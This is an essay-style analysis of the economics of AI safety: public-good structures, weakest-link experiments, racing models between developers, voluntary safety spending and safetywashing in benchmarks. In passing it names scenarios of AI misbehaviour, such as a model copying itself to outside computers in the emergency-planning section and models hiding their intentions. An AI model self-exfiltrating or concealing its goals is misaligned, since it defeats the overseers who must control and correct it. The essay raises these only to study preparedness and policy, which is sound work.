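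Recklessness also weakens other companies' reasons to be careful. If a developer and its nine rivals each had a 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the developer would lower the overall risk by 1.7 percentage points by eliminating its own. If each rival's risk were 20 per cent, the same work would lower the overall risk by only 0.3 points, because a catastrophe would probably happen anyway.

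These figures hold only if the developers fail independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, their failures would tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be closer to 2 per cent than to 18. In practice companies share some methods and differ in others, so the true figure would lie between the two.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites the "unilateralist's curse", in which the more well-meaning actors there are working without coordination, the more likely it is that at least one does harm by mistake. Suppose ten developers each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous model safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 65 per cent.

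### The minimum-effort experiments

The theory of the weakest link allows both a good outcome and a bad one, but does not predict which one people will reach. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested this with groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates. In each round, every student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student earned 60 cents plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort.

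If everybody chose 7, each student earned $1.30. A student who chose 1 was sure of 70 cents. But a student who chose 7 earned only 10 cents if anyone else in the group chose 1. After each round, the students learned the lowest choice.

The students' first choices of effort were widely spread, but by the tenth round 72 per cent had reached the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96 per cent were choosing 7. When the cost was restored, 84 per cent of the same students were back at the lowest level within five rounds.

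Pairs did much better. When two students stayed together, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairings every round, choices showed no clear trend.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what others would do, since the students clearly understood their incentives when effort was free. The payoffs show why this uncertainty is a much bigger problem in a large group. For a player who is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects the others to do so too, 7 is the better choice only if the chance that all of them pick it is above 50 per cent. A player with one partner therefore needs to be just over 50 per cent sure of that partner, while a player in a group of sixteen needs to be over 95 per cent sure of each of the other fifteen.

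A related experiment by the same team made earnings depend on the group's median effort, so one low choice could not ruin the result. Groups of nine settled at whatever median they started with rather than collapsing. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, warn against comparing the two results too directly, because the penalties for not matching the group also differed.

Researchers disagree about how general the collapse is. Devetag and Ortmann list several replications, some with as few as six players, but conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception in and outside the laboratory. Groups did better when effort cost less, when success paid more and when they had more rounds to experiment. In a related two-player game, letting both players send messages eliminated the failure. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, instead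 call the evidence for failure in weakest-link games overwhelming, with rare exceptions. Much of the disagreement is about which conditions count as normal. AI companies deal with the same rivals for years, which should help, but unlike the students, they never learn the true minimum effort.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggest a solution in which each player makes a binding promise to match the lowest investment among the others. Players who make this promise cannot have their investment wasted because someone else invested less, and if all make it, the group can reach the highest level. They propose to enforce these promises with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold the players' deposits and release them automatically. This could work for contributions of money, but it is much harder to see how a program could check whether a company had tested a model thoroughly.

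Hidden costs are another obstacle. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that when members of a weakest-link group know only their own costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient. An AI company may not know whether a rival does little testing because it doesn't care or because testing is expensive for it.

### Barrett's two additions

Hirshleifer's rules describe what people do, so they leave out goods that depend on people refraining from something. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett kept the three structures, calling them aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts, and added mutual restraint and coordination.

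Mutual restraint depends on countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. It needs no direct funding, but each country may be tempted to break the rule while others keep it. Coordination depends on countries doing the same thing, such as using one standard for measuring time. Once enough countries adopt a standard, the rest follow for their own convenience, so it needs little enforcement. A common format for reporting AI incidents might spread this way, because a company's reports become more useful when other companies can compare them with their own.

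AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, was early in applying Barrett's scheme to the development of a safe superintelligence. It assumed that governments would lead this work, and classed the technical problems, such as giving a system the right values and keeping it under control, as a single best effort, like defending Earth against asteroids. As long as there was no race, at least one country would probably try seriously to solve them for its own sake. But leaders might try to keep the benefits for their own country, and their rivals, fearing this, might start a race and neglect safety. Preventing both dangers required mutual restraint. AI Impacts hoped for something like the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which arose partly because governments on all sides understood what nuclear war would mean.

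The assumption about governments now looks wrong, because companies have built the leading systems. But the division between technical work and restraint does not depend on it, and companies have the same reasons to race as governments. Companies can earn money from some safety research, which makes a single best effort more likely, but they also have investors who would resent a pause.

In 2025, Blomquist and colleagues also assigned AI safety tasks to structures, but used only the three original ones. They agreed with AI Impacts that fundamental technical advances, such as mathematical methods for verifying a system's behaviour, are a best shot. They classed basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every country where people develop or deploy AI as a weakest link, because unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone, just as an outbreak of disease can. They treated jointly developing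 standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort that requires broad participation.

That last choice covers only half of the task. Many experts can each improve a draft standard, so writing one is plausibly a matter of summation, but complying with it is much closer to a weakest-link problem. The list also leaves out restraint, which is a serious omission because competition drives so much of the risk in this field.

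People may not all want restraint. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, objected that Barrett had stretched the idea of a public good to cover bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, even though many people don't regard such bans as benefits. The same objection applies to slowing AI, because the public-goods account explains why people fail to supply what they all want but doesn't show that they all want it. Someone who expects faster progress to cure diseases, and who thinks the risks are small, will see a pause as a harm imposed on them.

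### The five remedies by structure

The table applies these distinctions to the five structural remedies. It lists the instruments that address the typical failure, whether or not anyone is likely to adopt them.

| Remedy | Structure | Who must act | Typical failure | Fitting instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared safety knowledge** | Best-shot for breakthroughs, summation for routine testing, weakest-link for use | One capable team to discover, every developer to apply | Each waits for another, or the method goes unused | Concentrated funding and prizes, then a duty to adopt |
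| **Common minimum standards** | Weakest-link | Every developer and jurisdiction | All settle at a low level | A binding minimum, with help for those who cannot afford it |
| **Restraint in pace** | Mutual restraint | Every developer near the frontier | One continues and the others resume | A verified agreement with penalties |
| **Response capacity** | Mostly summation, with weak links and some best shots | Governments, infrastructure operators and software makers | Too little spending and unprotected gaps | Pooled funding and support for the least protected |
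| **Help for society to adapt** | Mostly summation | Governments and taxpayers | Each contributes too little | Taxation |

Minimum standards suit the weakest-link structure because a legal minimum tells everyone what to expect from the others, a benefit that Hirshleifer's formula alone does not show. In the experiments, students failed because they could not tell which level the others would choose. Varian similarly argues that, under the weakest-link rule, making developers pay for every failure does not generally produce the right effort. A court does better to set a standard of due care and charge only those who fall below it, partly because the standard gives developers a level to converge on.

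A minimum standard that covers only some of the links can do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no rules at all. Suitable standards for both companies act as a commitment device and improve safety and performance together. This is a theoretical result about two firms, but it gives regulators a reason to be wary of rules that cover only the uses of AI and not the underlying model.

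Response capacity is the hardest remedy to classify because its parts fall into all three categories. Writing a software patch is a best-shot remedy, since one team can do it for every user. Installing the patch is a weakest-link remedy wherever a single unpatched machine lets attackers into a shared network. Emergency staff and spare equipment follow summation, since each contribution adds to the total. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that preventing cyberattacks with AI takes international cooperation on norms and enforcement, which no actor can supply alone. A country can still do much to protect itself by hardening its own hospitals and power stations.

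The benefits of helping society adapt are also partly local. A government that retrains its workers protects them even if its neighbours do nothing. Taxes on AI are the exception, because they achieve less if only a few countries adopt them.

### A method that one laboratory finds and every laboratory must use

Discovering a new alignment method is a best-shot problem, because only one team has to succeed and publication makes the result available to all. Adopting it is closer to a weakest-link problem, because even if nine out of ten developers use the method, the tenth can still build a system that harms everyone.

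The distinction between these kinds of remedy affects where money should go. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. The forum post *Best practices already exist* goes further, arguing that finding more best practices should not be the priority. If that is right, funding more research strengthens a link that is already strong.

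The argument is convincing for today's incidents but weaker for future systems. Methods that would have prevented a known failure may not work on a much more capable model, and a law requiring everyone to use an inadequate method would leave everyone exposed. Discovery would then be the limiting step again. Since no one knows how long existing methods will keep working, it makes sense to fund both discovery and adoption, though adoption is more obviously neglected at present.

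Partial adoption is still worthwhile, as the multiplied risks showed. When developers are about equally dangerous, each one that adopts a method brings a similar benefit. Reaching the last developer becomes urgent only if it is much more dangerous than the rest. That is plausible, because the companies least willing to adopt a method may also be the most careless in other ways.

### When one developer carries on

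The value of restraint by most developers depends on what makes AI dangerous. If each active developer adds its own 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, a pause by nine of ten cuts the overall risk from 18 per cent to 2. But if the danger comes from anyone reaching a particular capability, the same pause may achieve almost nothing, because the tenth developer could reach it alone.

In that second situation, the relevant quantity is the progress of the most advanced developer. The numbers 2, 5 and 8, which earlier stood for efforts, now represent how far three developers have got. If those at 2 and 5 stop, the frontier keeps moving as before. If only the leader stops, the frontier stays at 8 until another developer passes it, so the pause lasts only as long as the leader's head start. Restraint therefore has to include everyone who could soon reach the dangerous level, though it can leave out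 those who are far behind.

Restraint therefore looks like a weakest link, but the incentives may be quite different from those in the minimum-effort game, where a student who knew that everyone else would choose 7 would choose 7 as well. In a chapter on disease eradication for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett asks whether the last infected country would gain by eliminating the disease once all the others had. If it would, countries mainly need to coordinate. Otherwise they face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back whatever the others do, and an agreement needs enforcement.

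The last AI developer still racing might gain a great deal by continuing, since it would have the market to itself. But a developer that fears a catastrophe and races only because its rivals do would stop if it could be sure that they had stopped. Developers of this second kind need credible information about one another, so inspection might be enough. Those that would continue anyway need to expect a penalty larger than what they would gain. Because they have an incentive to claim that they race only out of fear, an agreement that relies on inspection alone could fail if even one member is lying about its motives.

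## Is safety research a private asset or a public good?

In the earlier example, the safeguard was worth the same to each of the five developers, no matter who paid for it. But real safety research is often worth most to the company that does it. If it is worth enough, companies will pay for it out of self-interest, and the shortfall may be small. This view treats safety research as a private asset, like a better engine or a trusted brand. The opposing view treats it as a public good, which companies will keep neglecting. Each view is right about some kinds of safety research.

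### Why companies might pay for safety themselves

The case for calling safety research a private asset is that customers will pay for safety. A bank that wants an AI model to answer its clients' questions will pay more for one that doesn't invent fees or leak account details. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that economists generally accept this reasoning for ordinary products. If buyers know how safe each product is, they avoid the dangerous ones or pay less for them, so manufacturers invest in safety.

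Accidents also hurt the company that causes them. It may lose its reputation, face lawsuits and provoke burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has good reason to avoid accidents.

Safety research can produce methods that a company would want even if it had no interest in safety. Early language models were awkward to use because they tended to continue a piece of text rather than do what the user asked. Alignment researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT.

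Askell and colleagues add that a company that seeks only profit is a worst case, because people who work at AI companies care about the effects of their products. Even so, they doubt that existing incentives are strong enough. Customers can reward only the safety they can observe, and they can't inspect a complex AI model, just as they can't inspect the software that flies an aircraft. Developers may also misjudge the safety of their own systems. The success of human feedback shows that some alignment work sells, but not that all of it will. For example, a method for detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions may not make the model more pleasant to use.

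### Why they might pay too little

One argument for treating safety research as a public good is that its findings spread easily. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies can use intellectual property to restrict the results for a while, but that the results eventually influence the whole field. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of training from human feedback in 2017, and competitors now train their chatbots with that method or ones derived from it. Because copying a method is cheaper than discovering it, the company that paid for the discovery may gain only a short lead.

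Much of the harm that safety research prevents would also have fallen on people outside the market. Askell and colleagues give the example of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles recalled in 2018 for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the vehicles' buyers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives an AI example (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. The report calls this kind of externality a typical market failure.

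According to Bengio and colleagues, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. A company that takes time for extra testing may also lose its lead. Courts could restore some of that incentive by making companies pay for the damage, but a victim may struggle to connect an injury to a particular design choice, especially when the company keeps its risk management private. Responsibility is also divided among the model's developer, the companies that build applications on it and the people who use them. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether existing liability law is adequate for these problems.

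A company would have more reason to do safety research if it kept the findings secret, but its rivals' models would then remain as dangerous as before, and everyone would still be exposed to them. Ordinary inventions raise a similar conflict, which patents ease by giving inventors a temporary monopoly in exchange for publication. Patents suit safety methods poorly because rivals' models would be less safe while the monopoly lasted.

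Safety research can be both a private asset and a public good. A company can profit from a great deal of it and still stop far too early, just as the five developers stopped at nine units of the safeguard when 499 would have been best for everyone.

### From product reliability to shared emergencies

How much a company stops short depends on who benefits from the work and whether rivals can use it.

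| Kind of work | Who benefits most | Whether rivals can use it | Likely voluntary supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product reliability** | Paying customers | Only with difficulty, if the details stay secret | Good |
| **Published alignment methods** | Customers, rivals and the public | Yes | Good if they improve products, otherwise poor |
| **Safeguards against misuse** | Potential victims | Partly | Uneven, depending on reputation and law |
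| **Shared response capacity** | Everyone exposed to an incident | Yes | Poor |

Microsoft warned that people could use facial recognition to invade privacy or suppress political speech, and it called for regulation that would oblige every company to invest in reducing these risks. Askell and colleagues point out that if a developer is not liable for the harm and no rule requires safeguards, it might find that they cost more than they bring in, even if it wants to prevent misuse.

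### Who pays for reliability in a supply chain

Even when customers will pay for safety, the company best placed to provide it may not receive enough of the money. Tsoy explains why with a model of a supply chain in which a provider sells access to its language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation. In the main version of Tsoy's model, the provider bears none of that loss. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The provider's training benefits every agency, while an agency's own training benefits only itself but fits its needs better.

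The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates a separate access fee with each agency. The agencies add whatever safety training they want and finally decide how much to sell.

The provider and each agency negotiate a fee that splits the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power, with the other agencies' fees taken as given. A safer model is worth more to an agency, so the provider can charge more for it. But the provider has already spent its money on safety when negotiations start, and the agency keeps part of the gain.

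Suppose extra training would cost the provider 30 and save each of five agencies 10, for a net gain of 20 across the industry. If the provider can collect only half of each saving, it receives 25 and decides against the training. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, because everyone would be better off if each agency paid 7, but separate negotiations don't produce that agreement.

Competition pushes the agencies in the other direction, because an agency that has fewer accidents can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry. If five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety training halves the avoidable cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about 53 per cent more training than would maximise the industry's profit. That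 is still about 3 per cent less than would maximise the industry's profit and customers' gains combined.

While the agencies are still investing, if the provider spends a little more, it only replaces some of their spending. When the provider invests too little, work is duplicated because five agencies each pay for training that the provider could have done once. Products become safer only when the provider invests so much that the agencies stop investing.

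A legal minimum never reduces safety investment in Tsoy's model, but it can in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs and competition. Very strict rules could still drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more training. This is a serious limit because the model depends on losses that the agencies notice and can pay for. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would not be the agency's customers, and the damage could far exceed what the agency or the provider owned. Neither would have had a financial reason to prevent more than a fraction of it. The model supports the private-asset view for everyday reliability but gives no reason to expect that markets will pay to prevent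 a catastrophe.

### Preparing for emergencies together

Response capacity shared across the industry is at the public-good end of the scale. Mengesha attributes its neglect to the gap between private and social returns, because companies profit from speed and market share while society needs the ability to absorb shocks.

Preparation also has drawbacks for a company. A written plan that commits it to shut down a service under certain conditions limits its managers' freedom and shows regulators and competitors what it is prepared to give up. Choosing the warning signs takes work, and mistakes lead either to false alarms, which damage credibility, or to missed warnings, which let harm build up. Someone then has to keep the monitoring going for years. Without steady funding, it declines into occasional checks that give no useful warning, which makes the whole effort look even less worth funding.

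Leading developers have safety policies with firm triggers for tighter precautions, but Mengesha finds that these mainly cover decisions inside one company. Suppose a model copies itself to outside computers but fails to make itself more capable. It isn't clear how dangerous this would be, and cloud providers, other developers and government agencies might all have to act. At present they would learn of one another's plans only during the emergency. If a company prepares alone, its procedures may not fit with anyone else's, which would make preparation less valuable to it.

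Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file what they would do in each, when, and with what resources. Those who file good plans might get access to government contracts or public computing power, and a company that failed to act on its plan might forfeit a bond. These are selective incentives of the kind Olson described, because only those who file plans can earn the rewards. A government would still have to run the registry and pay for the rewards.

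### What companies have provided voluntarily

Companies rarely say how much they spend on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for research and development in the single week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures of what happens inside AI laboratories, one of which is how they allocate computing power. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

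Even a small percentage of an AI company's spending can be a large sum. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, 6 per cent of that half would be about 300 million dollars for the quarter. Some of the work this money paid for would produce findings that others could use, and some would only improve Anthropic's own products.

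Companies seem more willing to fund safety work that protects their own systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the figure that OpenAI gave for its new monitoring in August. An overhead can't be compared directly with a share of research, but this is a considerable expense. The monitoring also has a private return, since OpenAI would suffer if its own models misbehaved.

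Joint funding has been much smaller. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund for independent research. The fund started with just over $10 million, including donations from philanthropists. That is roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic alone spent on computing power and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

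Companies also publish some of what they learn and plan. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. They found little evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term. Companies still keep private much of what they know about their training data and internal tests.

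In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far, over four years. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team never came close to receiving this amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at only 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year, after both of its leaders had resigned.

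The terms of the promise were also vague. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent a year for four years or 5 per cent a year. Even if kept in full, the promise would soon have covered only a small share of OpenAI's computing power. You estimates that the company's spending on computing power triples every year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fifth of what it had in 2023 would be less than 1 per cent of what it had in 2026.

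These reports concern one team, and OpenAI did other safety work at the same time. But the episode shows that a voluntary promise guarantees little when its terms are unclear and nobody outside the company can check whether it is kept.

### The trouble with counting safety research

Even an honest company would struggle to say how much of its research is about safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores on safety tests mostly reflect how capable a model is. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means they are exactly reversed.

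The table gives some of their results. A higher score on each test means a safer model.

| What the test measures | Name of the test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
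| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP biosecurity | −88% |

Tests of capability correlated with one another at about 68 per cent on average, so the first three safety tests in the table followed capability at least as closely as capability tests usually do. Ren and colleagues found that around half of safety tests correlated highly with capability. A company could improve its scores on such tests by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and attribute it to public relations, researchers' wish to appeal to funders, and a habit of assuming that anything a safety team publishes is about safety. They recommend that new safety tests be published with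 their correlation with capability, and that developers claim progress only when safety has improved by more than capability alone would explain.

These correlations also suggest which safety work companies will do anyway. If a property improves as models become more capable, companies will tend to supply it by building better products. If it gets worse, someone has to pay for separate work to counteract this. Companies may still fund some of that work themselves, because a customer such as a bank may well pay extra for a model that resists manipulation. The correlations also can't show what caused an improvement, since the companies with the most capable models may also do more safety training.

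Later studies support the view that safety and capability are partly separate, but they also give reasons for caution about safety tests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that safety training reduced their vulnerability much more than general progress would predict, so money spent on safety can buy improvements that capability research does not supply. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence from several tests that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), tests may rate a model as advanced as GPT-5 as less safe than the much older GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

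In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. The three tests that most models completed ranked the same 18 models differently. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. Scores that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records correlated at 71 per cent with scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that models recognised as safe correlated at only 16 per cent. On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. Whether safety appears to follow capability can therefore depend on how researchers score a single test.

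Blomquist and colleagues describe a deeper overlap between safety and capabilities research, since some safety measures advance capabilities and others need advanced capabilities to work. Sharing such measures may also spread abilities that governments consider dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that committing in advance to a fixed share for safety sacrifices little unless safety work also advances capability.

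Suppose a laboratory devotes 10 per cent of its research to making models follow instructions, 4 per cent to preventing misuse and 1 per cent to emergency plans with other companies. Its safety share is 15 per cent if all three count, 5 per cent if instruction-following is excluded and 1 per cent if only the emergency plans count. A company that wants to look responsible will choose the broadest definition, while a critic may choose the narrowest.

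Better records would help, and Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose of each computing job. They also suggest where to draw the line between capability research and other research. They think that, with additional safeguards, auditors could limit errors to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check whether a company had cut capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power, as in their example. But an error of that size in measuring safety work would be as large as the whole share that Anthropic reported.

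## How competition between developers penalises caution

Developers would still have a reason to spend too little on safety even if records of that spending were accurate. Careful testing takes time, staff and computing power, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. This pressure works differently from free riding and needs different remedies, though people often confuse the two.

### Free riding and racing

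A developer in a race loses by being careful even if nobody copies its safety work. This differs from free riding, in which a company saves money because somebody else's safety work protects it too. Suppose two equally capable companies compete for a contract worth 100 million dollars, which goes to whichever finishes first. If both spend an extra month on testing, each has an even chance. If one skips the month, its chance rises to 80 per cent, and the careful company's expected revenue falls from 50 million to 20 million dollars. Keeping its test results secret would not recover any of that loss.

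Keeping safety research secret would discourage free riding, because the rival could no longer use the results, but it would not slow the race. Splitting the contract equally between the two companies would end the race, but each would still hope that the other paid for any safety research they could both use.

Competition can lead a company either to rush its AI release or to delay it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of going first can make firms release AI too early, especially when their technology is similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments, and then too few firms enter the market.

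### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without free riding, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Safety costs no money in this model, but it lowers a team's score.

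Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium all n teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s·e, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team gains e if that AI is its own. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut has only added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

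s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e·n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The table shows the results of this formula and the formulas for better-informed teams when μ = 1.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
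| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The danger comes from hostility between teams. If teams did not mind losing to one another, none would have a reason to cut safety, even if each cared only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. A higher μ also reduces the danger, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by taking risks. At μ = 2, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose complete safety.

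More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. If the teams are completely hostile to each other, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.1 brings a 90 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader took more care than that, the runner-up could overtake it by taking less care.

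### Models from 2026

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also let firms choose only once, but give each a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. They confirm that adding firms makes the race more dangerous, because firms shift money from safety to speed.

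They also find that above a critical number of firms, everyone keeps racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for the firm that does it. This cannot happen in the 2013 model, where winning is never worse than a disaster caused by someone else. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

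The same critical number of competitors determines whether limits on computing power help. Giving each firm more resources raises the risk in a crowded race, but can lower it when there are few competitors, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. A regulator that rationed chips among three or four developers could therefore increase the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is.

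| Danger of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, but not an all-out race |

In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and λ lies between them at 0.9. Two evenly matched firms would each earn 16 per cent more if both kept pace with safety than if both raced. But if the leader slows for a while and its rival never does, the leader ends up 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout. Each firm will therefore choose whichever of the two strategies it expects the other to choose.

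That makes the middle case different from a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies that label to the AI race, while the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects it. If the middle case applies, developers mainly need assurance about one another, but assurance will not be enough if the danger is below the lower limit.

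Fudenberg and Koh also revise the 2013 result about information. In the 2013 model, information was dangerous because a leader that knew a rival was close took more risks. Teams in that model chose only once, so none could respond to a rival that broke an agreed pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, firms can respond, and pacing survives only if they cannot hide new models for long, because firms gain more from cheating when detection is slow, as in the five developers' pact. AI companies have competed for years and can respond to each other's moves, so the later result probably fits them better, though a leader that learns a rival is close behind might still cut corners.

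*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories to examine how much of the danger comes from the race itself and how much from each developer ignoring the harm it might do to others. In its starting scenario, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. If all three were held to the same limit on the share of computing power devoted to capability research, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 per cent.

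Removing only the prize for coming first would close more than nine-tenths of that gap. The prize's share depends on which cause is removed first, and averaging over both orders puts it at 65 per cent. If the initial risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent. These figures are calculated rather than measured, by taking the laboratories' speed as given and attributing to the contest whatever the other motives cannot explain.

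The same model implies that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Each could still free ride on the others' capability research, but they would not race. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, so the result is more useful for distinguishing free riding from racing than as a policy.

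The models' results differ somewhat on whether one cautious company can slow its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to slowing down itself. In the three-laboratory calculation, rivals slow only part of the way, and one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants behaved much as these models would suggest. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Companies that are behind may therefore be the hardest to persuade to develop AI cautiously.

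### Developers' own account of the race

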